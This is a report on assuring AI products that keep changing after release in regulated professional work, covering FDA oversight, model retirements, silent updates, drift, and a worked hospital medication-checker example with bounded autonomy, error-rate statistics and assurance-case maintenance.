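# Assuring AI systems that keep changing in regulated professional work

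## AI systems that change and professions that answer for their work

Pharmacists, doctors, lawyers, auditors, pilots and bank staff now use artificial intelligence (AI) products for part of their work, to flag errors, draft documents or recommend decisions. The companies that make these products keep changing them after release. An iteratively updated AI system is a product whose behaviour changes after release through retraining, a new underlying model, or changes to its prompts (the standing written instructions that a language model receives with each request), data sources or filters. The law still holds a named person or firm answerable for the result. A pharmacist, for example, remains responsible for the dose dispensed, whichever version of the software was running.

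In this report, a version is one fixed combination of model, prompts, data sources, filters and settings. Changing any of them makes a new version. Many products run on a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that often comes from another company, so the product maker may not control every part of a version. A system's intended use is the task, setting, users, and patients or clients it is released for.

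Product names do not reliably identify versions. In *Same Name, Moving Target*, Zhang (2026) objected to a review of AI in mental health care on the ground that "GPT-4" covered a series of releases during the years the review searched, and that their behaviour differed materially.

### Why one approval suits a fixed device

Before release, the maker tests the device and the regulator examines the tests. Approval rests on the assumption that the device in use is the same as the one tested. For a catheter, that assumption holds as long as the factory keeps making the same catheter.

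The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, distinguished "locked" from adaptive algorithms in its 2019 *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*. A locked algorithm gives the same result each time it receives the same input, and use does not change it, so the test results that supported its approval can still apply. An adaptive algorithm changes through a defined learning process, so the same scan may produce different outputs before and after an update. After such a change, the test results describe a version the hospital no longer uses. The agency's web page *Artificial Intelligence in Software as a Medical Device* still states that the traditional approach to regulating devices "was not designed for" adaptive AI.

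The main reason not to approve every change afresh is that the approval process works on a scale of years, while the components change in weeks. *Regulating AI Adaptation* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) traced 416 AI medical devices through FDA records up to mid-2023 and found that 101 had at least one recorded update, a median of 17 months after the previous approval. Only six reported retraining on new data. The records leave out changes that makers judged too small to need a new submission, so the true number of changes was probably higher. The FDA has since opened a route for approving some changes in advance, the predetermined change control plan.

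Generative AI, which produces free text or images, makes the inference even harder to justify. In August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on it in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that sets no policy. One of its questions, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), is whether the agency could accept more uncertainty before marketing in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, doubts that the agency will easily do this, because its device centre has suggested such a trade before but been reluctant to make it in practice. MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that no medical device on the US market yet used generative AI in a regulated way.

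### How a system changes

The most familiar kind of change is planned retraining, in which the maker trains the model again, usually on more data, and releases a new version. Transpara, a commercial program that scores mammograms (breast X-rays) from 1 to 10 for cancer risk, went from version 1.7 to 2.1 with more training data and a changed architecture. Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, ran both versions on 117,709 past examinations from the Norwegian screening programme. Of 737 cancers that screening had found, the old version gave the top score to 642 and the new one to 689. This net gain of 47 reflects 58 cancers that rose to the top score and 11 that fell from it.

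The same data contained 200 interval cancers, which doctors diagnosed between screening rounds. The old release gave 90 of them the top score and the new release gave 89, but 23 cancers had risen to the top score and 24 had dropped below it. A radiology department that compared only the totals would miss these changes.

Retraining can also improve a model's performance at one hospital and worsen it at another. Wu and colleagues trained models to detect a collapsed lung on chest X-rays, then retrained each on 5,000 images from a second hospital. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient with the condition above one without it (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). Retraining raised AUC at the second hospital by 0.075 on average and lowered it at the first by 0.176. Including the first hospital's images in the retraining would probably reduce that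 drop, but the maker would still have to check performance at both hospitals.

The supplier of a foundation model decides when to replace it. On 23 November 2026 the AI company Anthropic told developers that Claude Opus 4.5 would retire on 22 January 2027. Its *Model deprecations* page lists Claude Opus 5.5 as the recommended replacement. Requests to a retired model fail, so companies with products built on Opus 4.5 had 60 days to choose a successor, test it and release the result.

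Many developers miss the shutdown date for the AI models they use. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, searched public code repositories for changes that moved applications off retired models, and estimated that 82% of these migrations came after the shutdown. Notice periods ranged from two weeks to a year, and developers tended to migrate earlier when they had longer notice: 89% of migrations from Anthropic's models were late, against 13% for an OpenAI service with a full year's notice. These are open-source projects, many of them perhaps not in active use, and reviewers classed only 40% of the genuine late migrations as repairs to a working product. A hospital supplier ought to do better, but some failures are hard to notice. Kim found an application for identifying dog breeds that hid the error from its retired model and answered "Golden Retriever" every time. A medication checker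 that failed in a similar way might raise no flags, and the pharmacy could mistake this for a lack of medication problems.

A replacement model installed by the deadline may still behave differently from the old one. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026) reports upgrades that raised the average score but gave reliably worse results on up to 8.3% of test items. A product may call the model several times for one request, to check safety, sort the query and write the answer, and *AI Assurance* (2026) recommends revalidating each of those steps. The FDA holds the device maker responsible for evaluating the finished device, whoever supplied the model inside it, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The agency is still asking how makers should detect a supplier's changes.

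Edits to prompts, data sources or filters are quicker and easier to overlook. On 16 April 2026 Anthropic instructed Claude Code, its programming assistant, to use at most 25 words between steps and at most 100 in a final answer unless the task needed more. Combined with other prompt changes, the instruction hurt the quality of the code, and the company removed it four days later. Broader tests afterwards showed a 3 percent drop in quality, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*. Two other changes had caused trouble in the preceding weeks. At first, Anthropic found the complaints hard to tell from normal variation, and its own tests did not reproduce the problems. In a medication checker, similar edits would include a new edition of the drug-interaction table or a filter that hides minor warnings.

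In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) argue that current governance frameworks focus mainly on changes to the model itself and much less on these surrounding parts. They define a "silent update" as a change that materially affects what users see without a corresponding public disclosure. They scored nine companies that sell access to their own models. Five documented a way to pin a fixed release, but none published enough for an outsider to confirm that the model it was serving was the one in its safety evaluation. The scores measure disclosure in public documents, so they don't show how often silent updates happen, but they do mean that a hospital cannot rule one out by reading the supplier's website.

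Local recalibration adjusts a product to one site. Many AI systems produce a score, and a threshold turns the score into an action such as recalling a patient. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) ran Google's mammography system at two London screening services without letting it affect care. At the starting threshold, the system would have recalled 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. After about two weeks the team made the threshold stricter, and the system's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. The model stayed the same, but the threshold is a setting, so each adjustment made a new version of the system. Each version needed its own evidence because a stricter threshold can miss cancers as well as spare healthy women a recall. The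 whole trial included 73 cancers, too few to measure precisely how many more the stricter thresholds would miss.

### When the version stays the same

Drift is a change in performance caused by changes in cases, equipment or practice while the software version stays the same. The London trial needed a new threshold because of drift. Kelly and colleagues had set the original threshold on data from 2016, and by 2023 the cases had changed in ways that affected both the human readers and the software. Replacing a mammography machine can also change how the same software performs. In the same team's retrospective data, the system recalled 10.9% of women imaged on a newer model and 6.3% of those imaged on an older one from the same manufacturer.

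Unlike drift, an update has a date and an author, so a quality manager can require a test before it goes live. Lenz points out that US quality rules for devices tie checks after release to design changes, so a slow decline in performance without a design change may not prompt a check.

A language model may answer the same question differently on two occasions even if its version has not changed, so a fixed version is not necessarily "locked" in the FDA's sense. This randomness makes single comparisons hard to interpret. *Promise and pitfalls of AI chatbots in complex decision-making for thyroid nodules* reports the answers three chatbots gave to the same 12 clinical scenarios on two occasions about a year apart. Gemini changed its answer in seven scenarios, Copilot in five and ChatGPT in four, sometimes moving away from clinical guidelines. The changes probably reflect both new releases and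 chance, but two rounds of questions cannot separate the two effects.

Freezing the software therefore solves only part of the problem. It removes one source of change for as long as the supplier permits it, but the product may fit the hospital's patients less well each year.

### What makes a profession regulated

In a regulated profession, the law sets conditions for practice and holds practitioners to account for how they work. A pharmacist, for example, must have a licence, which requires training and registration. Pharmacists also have a duty of care, which means they must take reasonable care towards people whom a mistake could harm. The professional regulator can investigate poor practice and discipline pharmacists, up to removing them from the register. The pharmacist or the employer may also be liable for harm to a patient, who can then claim compensation. These arrangements vary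 by field, and in banking the firm bears much of the responsibility.

None of these arrangements applies to software by default. Writing about computer security in *Accountable partial understanding*, Dykstra (2026) observes that a colleague who signs off on a change can face questions, testify and be sanctioned, whereas a software agent's "approval" makes nobody responsible unless the organisation has arranged it. People also tend to admit when a problem is beyond their expertise, but Dykstra notes that current AI systems write with much the same fluency whether or not the answer has a sound basis.

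Lenz describes the evaluation proposed in the FDA's discussion paper as modelled on medical training, licensure, supervised practice and periodic re-evaluation. The analogy is useful for designing tests, but it is limited by how quickly an AI product can change. A licensing exam is informative for years because the person who passed it changes slowly and keeps most of what they knew. A supplier can replace the model behind a product overnight, and the new model may fail cases that the old one handled.

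### Assurance and human factors

Assurance uses evidence to justify confidence that a system is acceptably safe and effective for a stated use. For example, anyone who claims that an AI checker catches 80% of serious prescribing errors has to show which version was tested, whose prescriptions it was tested on, and why the figure should still hold next month.

Human factors is the study of how people perceive, decide and err when they work with equipment, together with the design methods based on that study. Specialists in the field ask whether people can do a particular job with a particular tool. A checker may perform as claimed and still leave pharmacists worse at finding the errors it misses, because of automation bias. This is the tendency to follow a machine's advice, or to assume all is well when it gives no warning, when one's own check would have shown the machine to be wrong. Updates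 raise further questions, such as whether users notice an unannounced change of model and work differently afterwards. *What Lies Beneath?* (Mohanty, Lim and Luther, 2025) reports an experiment on this question.

### The medication checker

A hypothetical hospital illustrates the two questions. Its pharmacy uses a medication checker that runs on an outside supplier's foundation model. The checker reads 10,000 prescriptions a week and flags suspect ones for a pharmacist. Each week, 200 of the prescriptions contain a serious error. Version 1 flags 1,000 prescriptions a week, including 160 of those 200.

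| Prescriptions per week | Serious error | No serious error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by version 1 | 160 | 840 | 1,000 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 8,960 | 9,000 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The checker alone therefore catches 80% of serious errors. Only 16% of its flags are correct, so pharmacists dismiss about five false alarms for each real error. The 40 errors it misses are among 9,000 unflagged prescriptions, or one in every 225. Pharmacists find 20 of those 40 through their own checks. If they also act on every correct flag, pharmacists and the checker together catch 180 of the 200 serious errors, or 90%, and miss 20 a week.

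The software accounts for 160 of the 180 in this hospital, and the other 20 depend on pharmacists checking unflagged prescriptions. If they stopped checking, the total would fall to 160 without any change to version 1, and a test of the software alone would not reveal the drop.

The hospital first decides what the checker may do without a pharmacist. It then writes down the safety argument, gathers evidence before first use, designs the pharmacists' review and decides who signs for what. For later updates, the maker seeks advance approval for the changes it can foresee, and each new version must be tested before release and explained to the people who use it. The checker is monitored throughout, and a version that turns out badly can be withdrawn.

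## Setting what the system may do alone

In the example hospital, the medication checker only raises flags, and a pharmacist releases every prescription, including the 9,000 a week without a flag. The hospital could save pharmacists' time by letting the checker release some of the unflagged prescriptions itself. This would be an example of bounded autonomy, in which the system acts without prior human approval, but only on listed tasks and under listed conditions.

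Releasing all 9,000 prescriptions automatically would be too dangerous, because without the pharmacists' own checks, the number of serious errors reaching patients would double from 20 a week to 40. The hospital needs a smaller group in which the checker very rarely misses an error. Suppose that 600 prescriptions a week look suitable, all of them repeats for patients whose treatment has not changed.

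### Writing the limits

The pharmacy could write its limits for version 1 like this:

| Limit | Rule for the medication checker |
|---|---|
| Tasks it may do alone | Release a repeat prescription for one of 12 listed medicines at the same dose as last time |
| Excluded cases | Patients who are under 18 or pregnant; no normal kidney test in the past six months; any new medicine, allergy or diagnosis since the last prescription |
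| Confidence threshold | Hand over any prescription that the checker scores below 99.9% for "no serious error" |
| Actions it has no technical permission to take | Change a dose, start or stop a medicine, delete a flag, edit these limits |
| Who receives a handed-over case | The duty pharmacist, or the senior pharmacist after 30 minutes; the medicine stays in the pharmacy until one of them decides |

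The task entry should be specific enough for two pharmacists to agree on whether it covers a given prescription. They could disagree about what counts as "routine repeats", and busy staff could gradually apply the term to more prescriptions. A narrow list also makes testing practical. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes the FDA's concern that generative products may accept too wide a range of inputs for the usual testing on a representative sample. The hospital can test a representative sample when the entry covers only twelve medicines at unchanged doses.

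Ordinary software can apply most of the exclusions before the case reaches the model, because age, test results and prescribing history are already in the patient's record. Missing information should also exclude a patient, because a blank kidney result may only mean that nobody did the test.

The confidence threshold is harder to get right. A score of 99.9% is useful only if about one in 1,000 prescriptions with that score contains a serious error, and the hospital has to check this on its own cases. A new version may score the same prescriptions differently, so different ones can pass an unchanged threshold.

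Technical permissions depend much less on the model than prompt instructions do. A language model may fail to follow a prompt that tells it not to change doses. If the checker's account on the prescribing system has no permission to edit doses, any attempt to change one fails. That protection remains when the supplier replaces the model, provided nobody has altered the account.

A maker can build the same idea into a product. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes UpDoc, a product with a language model that works under a clinician's supervision and that the FDA cleared in December 2025. The model handles the conversation, while a fixed protocol runs underneath. (MedTech Dive, which found no such device on the US market in September, may be counting differently.)

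Handing a case over is safe only if somebody has time to take it. It may also make a patient wait for a medicine that was correct. If the checker handed over 500 of the 600 prescriptions, letting it release the rest alone would save very little work. According to Innolitics, a consultancy that sells help with FDA applications, the agency's suggested tests would count both refusing too much and straying outside the permitted scope as failures. For systems that carry out several steps alone, the tests would also cover whether the system stops for a human before an irreversible action. The checker's releases are reversible until a patient takes the medicine, so a short delay before dispensing would give pharmacists a chance to withdraw a mistaken release.

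### The FDA's two axes

The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper offers a way to compare permissions like this one. Its framework has two axes, and risk rises along both. The horizontal axis is how independently the software acts. Lenz lists its four steps: non-directive information, information that directs an action, action under a health professional's supervision, and fully autonomous action. The vertical axis is the consequence of relying on a wrong output, from limited to severe.

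A score for a patient's future risk of heart disease is non-directive, while telling the patient to go to an emergency department directs an action. Severity can matter more than the type of output. In Innolitics' account of the FDA's examples, advice to use hydrocortisone on poison ivy ranks low and advice on adjusting a daily insulin dose ranks high, although both only provide information. Severity can also distinguish autonomous functions. MedTech Dive reports that the FDA contrasts prescribing antibiotics for strep throat with starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

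On this grid, the medication checker moves a long way to the right when it stops flagging and starts releasing, even if the model does not change. The hospital can compensate by keeping the severity of possible errors low. A mistaken repeat of a skin cream will rarely do much harm. Methotrexate, which patients with arthritis take once a week, can kill if they take it daily, so it should not be among the 12 medicines.

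The FDA does not sharply separate the steps. Arnold & Porter notes that informing and directing may lie on a continuum, and that a chatbot may start with general information and become more directive as the conversation goes on. The FDA would therefore assess whole conversations, and adding "talk to your doctor" would not make an instruction less directive. It is also considering whether products for patients carry more risk than those for professionals, because patients may be less able to judge an answer. Sending too many or too few people to emergency care would count as a harm.

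Lenz compares the grid to ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. She treats independence as a proxy for probability, because a wrong output is more likely to cause harm when there is less oversight. This is a reasonable first guess, but it doesn't account for how good the oversight is. Pharmacists in the example catch half of the errors the checker misses. If they caught only a tenth, far more errors would reach patients, but the checker would stay in the same place on the FDA's horizontal axis.

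The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) also grades AI by independence. In its 2024 guidance on machine learning, a level 1 system assists a human, a level 2 system works with a human in a team, and a level 3 system ("advanced automation") decides and acts largely by itself. The guidance applies only to levels 1 and 2, whereas the FDA's grid extends to full autonomy. EASA's levels leave out severity because aviation engineers already classify failures by severity and set stricter requirements for the worst. A hospital has no such classification for every task, so the FDA's second axis, severity, is more useful there.

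Makers cannot yet use the grid to decide what to do. Covington points out that the FDA has not said how much scrutiny each region would bring, or how the regions relate to its existing device classes, which run from I (low risk) to III (high risk). The FDA also has not said which generative functions count as medical devices.

### Replies to the FDA

The comment period closed on 19 October 2026. The docket received more than 500 comments, and their advice differed widely, according to *GenAI*, a report by RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals.

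The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business federation whose members include device makers and suppliers of foundation models, supports the two axes in principle. It mainly objects that the FDA gives no consistent basis for placing a product on either axis, so makers could describe similar products differently and reviewers could disagree about the same product. The FDA says that a disclaimer does not make an output less directive, but the Chamber wants criteria for what would make one less directive, with worked examples from different areas of medicine.

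The Chamber also warns of "sharp discontinuities", where a small difference in description leads to a very different regulatory burden. Makers would then design products to get the lighter burden instead of to reduce the risk. The maker of the medication checker, for example, could add a button that a pharmacist must press before each release, and the product would move from "fully autonomous" to "supervised". If pharmacists pressed the button 600 times a week without reading the prescriptions, patients would be no safer.

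The Chamber's two requests partly conflict, though, because objective criteria create boundaries, and some products will fall just on either side of them. The FDA could reduce the problem by asking for gradually more evidence as measured risk rises, taking into account the share of errors that human reviewers catch. Developers would then gain little from adding a button for human review unless reviewers caught errors with it.

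On products for patients, the Chamber disagrees with the direction the FDA is considering. It argues that a tool offering information for a future appointment is much less risky than one recommending an immediate change of medication, even if patients use both. It suggests judging risk by how an output leads to action, including who reviews the output and how urgent the situation is. This seems a better guide than the type of user alone, but it still puts autonomous renewals near the risky end because nobody with clinical training reviews the output before it affects the patient.

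Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that health care provider groups want developers to be responsible for their products' safety and performance because developers are best placed to evaluate them. That argument is strong for the model itself but weaker for limits that a hospital writes, since the hospital chooses the medicines and the threshold.

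The American Medical Association (AMA) asked the FDA for oversight in proportion to risk. The AMA takes a firmer position in *Artificial intelligence can augment physicians but don't call it doctor*, which distinguishes AI as a supporting tool from the practice of medicine. The FDA's grid includes fully autonomous action but requires more evidence for it. Someone who regards prescribing as the practice of medicine could object to an autonomous prescriber even if its error rate were very low.

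Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that patients also sent comments. Before the docket opened, the National Health Council, which brings together patient organisations and other health bodies, had listed patient safety, consistent performance and public trust as its priorities. Consistent performance is a demanding standard for a product that changes every few months, because a patient cannot know which version handled a prescription.

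### Permission in practice: Utah and Garfield

Regulators have already let some systems act with very little human involvement. Utah was the first US state to let an AI chatbot, the online service Doctronic, renew prescriptions without a doctor, according to Constantin's *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (2026). According to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), state and federal law technically do not allow this, but Utah officials waived the requirements and the FDA signalled that it did not plan to intervene.

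By July 2026 the state's medical board wanted the pilot halted. *Utah Sandbox Approves AI Prescription Refills* (Yesil, 2026) reports that the state was still allowing automated renewals in October. A sandbox is a trial for which a regulator relaxes some rules. The case for the pilot is a severe shortage of clinicians. If patients would otherwise run out of blood pressure tablets, the chatbot could make some mistakes and still leave them better off, but even a small rise in errors counts against it if they could see a doctor promptly instead.

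One objection to the pilot is that evaluation should come first. Henry, in *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts*, quotes an op-ed on the pilot by the AMA's head, Dr Whyte, who argued that physicians must be able to trust that such systems "have been rigorously evaluated" before they enter patient care. In STAT's *Medical AI safety research must be ramped up now*, clinical safety researchers made the related argument that medicine is unprepared for AI that operates autonomously, citing Utah among their reasons.

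A renewal is safer than a first prescription in one respect, because a doctor has already chosen the medicine. The danger is that something may have changed since then, such as a pregnancy, failing kidneys or a second medicine that interacts with the first. A doctor might notice such a change in passing, but a chatbot will find it only if it asks the right question or has the right record. The excluded cases therefore matter more here than the list of medicines.

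In England, the Solicitors Regulation Authority approved Garfield AI, a law firm built on artificial intelligence, in 2025 (Computer Weekly, *Artificial intelligence-based law firm wins in court*, 2026). In June 2026 the firm won a trial for a freelance human-resources consultant with £7,000 in unpaid fees. Its system had prepared the witness statements, disclosure filings and trial bundles (the documents the court works from), according to Bar & Bench's *In a first, AI law firm helps HR consultant win trial*. *AI law firm wins court case in legal profession first* (Robbie, 2026) reports that no lawyer oversaw this work before the trial.

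Australasian Lawyer's *AI law firm wins at trial in a claimed world first* (2026) notes that the other side had a solicitor and a barrister. They had every reason to look for mistakes in Garfield's documents, and a judge then heard both sides. No one checks the system's work in this way for a patient in Utah. The possible loss was also limited to a sum of money known in advance. These features make a small debt claim a sensible place to try an autonomous system. They would be missing if the same firm drafted wills, where a mistake may surface only after the client has died.

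However, one win is very weak evidence of reliability, because a client with a good claim can win with mediocre documents. The same caution applies to Lawfairy, a law firm that relies on technology alone. *First satisfied client for groundbreaking technology-only law firm* (Rose, 2026) reports that the firm completed its first consumer case, a visa application by a Swiss national, in November 2026.

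### How many clean cases are enough

A regulator or hospital can grant permission in stages. At first, a professional checks every case. If the results are good, the system starts to act alone while professionals check a sample of its cases. The regulator or hospital has to decide how many good results to require before making this change.

Suppose that doctors review the first 250 renewals in a drug class and find no serious error. The true rate of serious errors, p, could still be well above zero. Each renewal has a 1 − p chance of being free of serious error, so the chance that all n renewals are is (1 − p)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, the highest rate compatible with a clean record is the value of p for which (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. For small rates, this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

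The table applies this to the 600 prescriptions a week that the hospital would like the checker to release.

| Cases reviewed, with no serious error | Highest plausible error rate | Serious errors per week at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 7.2 |
| 600 | 0.5% | 3 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.6 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.06 |

Finding no errors in 250 prescriptions is therefore still consistent with an error rate nearly three times the 0.44% found among all unflagged prescriptions. Even the 0.1% limit would allow about 31 serious errors a year. The formula does not determine whether preventing those errors is worth the pharmacists' time, so the hospital has to decide.

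The shortcut fails when there are very few cases. With only one, such as Garfield's trial, the exact calculation gives an upper limit of 95%, which rules out almost nothing.

All these figures assume that reviewers notice every serious error, but pharmacists in the example find only half of the serious errors in unflagged prescriptions. If they did no better during the trial period, the limit after 250 clean cases would be 2.4%, and the hospital would need about 6,000 clean cases to support a limit of 0.1%. A second pharmacist checking independently could reduce that number, but two people tend to overlook the same difficult cases, so the reduction would be smaller than if their mistakes were unrelated.

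The reviewed cases must also resemble the later ones. Twelve medicines with 250 error-free cases each give 3,000 cases, which support an average error rate below 0.1%, but the limit for each medicine separately is still 1.2%. A medicine with a true error rate of 1% would have about an 8% chance of passing its 250 cases without an error, and its higher rate could then go unnoticed in an average with the other 11.

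A good system can also fail the trial. A checker with a true error rate of 0.05%, half the permitted limit, would have only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 cases without a serious error. The hospital should therefore decide beforehand what it will do if one occurs. A trial that allows one error and still supports a limit of 0.1% needs about 4,700 cases. If the hospital instead extended the trial after each error until the results looked acceptable, the 95% confidence level would no longer hold.

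### What survives an update

Strictly, the count of clean cases applies only to the version that handled them. If the supplier replaces the model after 6,000 clean cases, the hospital's count for the new version starts at zero. For some tasks, the hospital can recover much of the evidence by running the new version on the old prescriptions.

Suppose the trial covered 6,600 eligible prescriptions, of which version 1 would have released 6,000 and handed over 600. Version 2 releases 5,900 of the same 6,000, which pharmacists have already judged safe, and 90 of the 600 that version 1 handed over. The count for version 1 does not cover these 90, so somebody has to look up or repeat the pharmacists' decisions on them. Until then, as many as 1.5% of version 2's releases could be wrong.

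If three of the 90 contained a serious error, version 2 would have made three errors in 5,990 releases. Even if reviewers missed nothing, that is compatible with a true rate of about 0.13%, which is over the hospital's limit. Yet the two versions would have made the same decision on 97% of the prescriptions.

This method works because the checker's decision is simple and the prescription does not depend on the version. A chatbot like Doctronic is different because a new version may ask different questions, and old transcripts contain only patients' answers to the old ones. Garfield's system writes documents, and a lawyer's approval of one draft does not carry over to a differently worded draft of the same claim. The count has to start again from zero, or close to it, for systems like these.

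A maker can reasonably cite a long record of safe versions as evidence that a small correction to a filter is likely to be safe. The same record is much weaker evidence for a new foundation model, which may change results for individual cases in both directions, as the new mammography version did.

The hospital therefore needs a default, and the simplest is to return to full checking whenever the version changes, unless a rerun of old cases supports keeping the permission. If pharmacists notice half of the errors, a full count requires 6,000 prescriptions, which takes ten weeks at 600 a week. A hospital with only 60 days' notice of a replacement, as with Claude Opus 4.5, could not finish the count before the old model was withdrawn. For a medicine with 20 repeats a week, even 3,000 cases would take almost three years. Few versions will stay in service that long, so a pharmacist should keep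 releasing that medicine unless reruns can supply the missing evidence.

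## Writing an assurance case that can be kept up to date

When version 2 of the medication checker replaces version 1, the hospital has to work out which old test results still apply. For automatic releases, this meant looking up the decisions on 90 prescriptions. The hospital also has to check the results behind everything else it believes about the checker and the pharmacists who use it. Staff can do this quickly only if they have already recorded which result supports which belief.

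An assurance case is a written argument that links a safety claim about a specified system in a specified setting to the evidence for that claim. Engineers in nuclear power, rail and air-traffic control have long written them, usually calling them "safety cases".

### The parts of a case

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a case into claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the checker flags at least 78% of serious errors". Evidence is a record that establishes a fact, such as a test report. The argument is the reason for thinking that the evidence supports the claim. It should be written down, although authors often leave it out because it seems obvious. For example, a good result on last year's prescriptions supports a claim about next month only if next month's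 prescriptions are similar, and the written argument should include that condition.

A case also needs a context, which states the version, users and setting that the claims cover. Finally, it should list defeaters, which are reasons the argument might fail even though the evidence is genuine. For example, a test report may be accurate but cover only errors that somebody had already caught.

Many engineers draw assurance cases as diagrams. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) uses Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), in which a claim is a "goal", an argument is a "strategy" that breaks the goal into smaller goals, and evidence is a "solution". For a small case, a table works just as well.

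### A case for the medication checker

The hospital's main claim is that, on average, no more than 30 serious errors a week get past both the checker and the pharmacists. The claim applies to version 1 of the checker in this pharmacy, where about 200 of the 10,000 prescriptions each week contain a serious error. Five smaller claims support the main one.

| Claim | Evidence, all from version 1 | Possible defeater |
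|---|---|---|
| 1. The checker flags at least 78% of serious errors | It flagged 960 of 1,200 serious errors in past prescriptions | The test set may contain only errors that somebody caught |
| 2. Pharmacists act on at least 98% of correct flags | They acted on all 160 in an audited week | More false alarms may lead them to dismiss flags by habit |
| 3. Pharmacists find at least 45% of the serious errors that the checker does not flag | They found 150 of 300 such errors in practice sessions | They may search harder in a practice session than on a busy shift |
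| 4. Fewer than 1 in 1,000 prescriptions that the checker releases alone contain a serious error | 6,000 clean cases | One risky medicine may be hidden in the average |
| 5. The checker cannot change a dose | Its account has no permission to edit doses, and test attempts failed | An administrator may widen the permissions |

Arithmetic connects the first four claims to the main one. If the checker flags 78% of 200 errors, it flags 156 and misses 44. Pharmacists who act on 98% of correct flags wrongly dismiss about three. If they find 45% of the 44 unflagged errors, about 24 remain, and automatic releases add at most 0.6. In total, about 28 errors get through, so the main claim holds even if each of the four claims is only just true. Claim 5 covers a separate danger, that the checker itself introduces an error.

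Claims 2 and 3 are about people, because the total depends on the pharmacists' work as well as on the software.

The total could also reach almost 31 if doctors began to make 220 serious errors a week instead of 200, even with no change in the software or the pharmacists. The figure of 200 is therefore an assumption about the context, and somebody has to check it from time to time.

### What an update does to the case

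Suppose that the supplier retires the foundation model and the maker builds version 2 on its successor. Lee and colleagues provide a template for this situation, the "continuous-evolution pattern". Its main claim is that the system remains acceptably safe after the update, and it has four supports:

- The maker followed a formal procedure for controlling changes.
- The new version shows no statistically significant degradation on safety tests compared with the old one.
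- Measurements from live use stay within limits that the organisation set beforehand.
- An audit trail shows that somebody revalidated and approved the updated case.

The pattern describes what a finished update should look like. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) proposes markings for tracking individual claims during the update, which an engineer attaches to each claim. "DeferredEvidence" marks a claim whose evidence is missing, postponed or in need of review. "ConfidenceMonitor" gives a claim a confidence score and a minimum, such as 0.95, and the claim reopens if the score falls below that minimum. The hospital can combine the two proposals in four steps.

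The first step is to find the evidence that came from version 1. Test reports on the software are easy to spot. Staff could more easily overlook the practice sessions with pharmacists, which also count as version 1 evidence because they used errors that version 1 had missed.

Next, the team marks the claims that relied on this evidence as open. It also marks the main claim as open, because that claim depends on their total. *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, an early paper on the problem, calls this a "ripple effect" and notes that standards require revision but give little advice on how to do it.

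The third step is to decide what to redo. Abeywickrama and colleagues sort claims into valid, invalid and uncertain, and attach an estimate of what new evidence would cost. The hospital's list might look like this:

| Claim | Status when version 2 arrives | Work needed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Checker flags errors | Invalid | Run version 2 on the same 1,200 errors | 1 day |
| 2. Pharmacists act on flags | Uncertain | Compare the number and wording of flags; repeat the audit if they differ | Up to 2 weeks |
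| 3. Pharmacists find unflagged errors | Uncertain | Repeat the practice sessions with errors that version 2 misses | 3 weeks |
| 4. Automatic releases are safe | Uncertain | Check the decisions on the 90 newly released prescriptions | 2 days |
| 5. Checker cannot change a dose | Valid | Confirm that nobody has altered the account | 10 minutes |

With 60 days' notice, the team should start with claim 1, because its results show which errors to use in the practice sessions for claim 3. Those sessions take the longest, so any delay to claim 1 delays the release.

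Version 2 can affect claim 3 even though the pharmacists are the same people. Suppose it flags 170 of the 200 weekly errors instead of 160, and the ten extra ones are all errors that pharmacists used to find themselves. Pharmacists now find only ten of the 30 unflagged errors, so their share has fallen from 50% to 33%, although they work as carefully as before. Twenty errors a week still reach patients, even though the software now flags 85% of errors instead of 80%.

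Claim 3 is now false, but the main claim is still true. New evidence alone cannot repair this case, so the team has to change the claims. If the team raises claim 1 to 83% and lowers claim 3 to 28%, the total again comes to about 28.

In the last step, the team replaces the old evidence, changes each marking to "EvidenceProvided", and enters the new version number and the date. A named person then approves the case. The hospital should also keep the case for version 1, since it may have to return to that version.

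A smaller update should need less work. If the maker only adds a filter that hides minor warnings, the team should rerun the 1,200 errors to check that the filter hides no serious ones, and find out whether pharmacists treat the shorter list of flags differently. It can leave claim 4 alone if the filter does not affect releases. Abeywickrama and colleagues cite a survey which found that existing methods for tracing the effects of a change tend to be too pessimistic. If a hospital reopened every claim after each edit, the review would take weeks, and staff would soon be tempted to skip it.

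### How far anyone has tested these proposals

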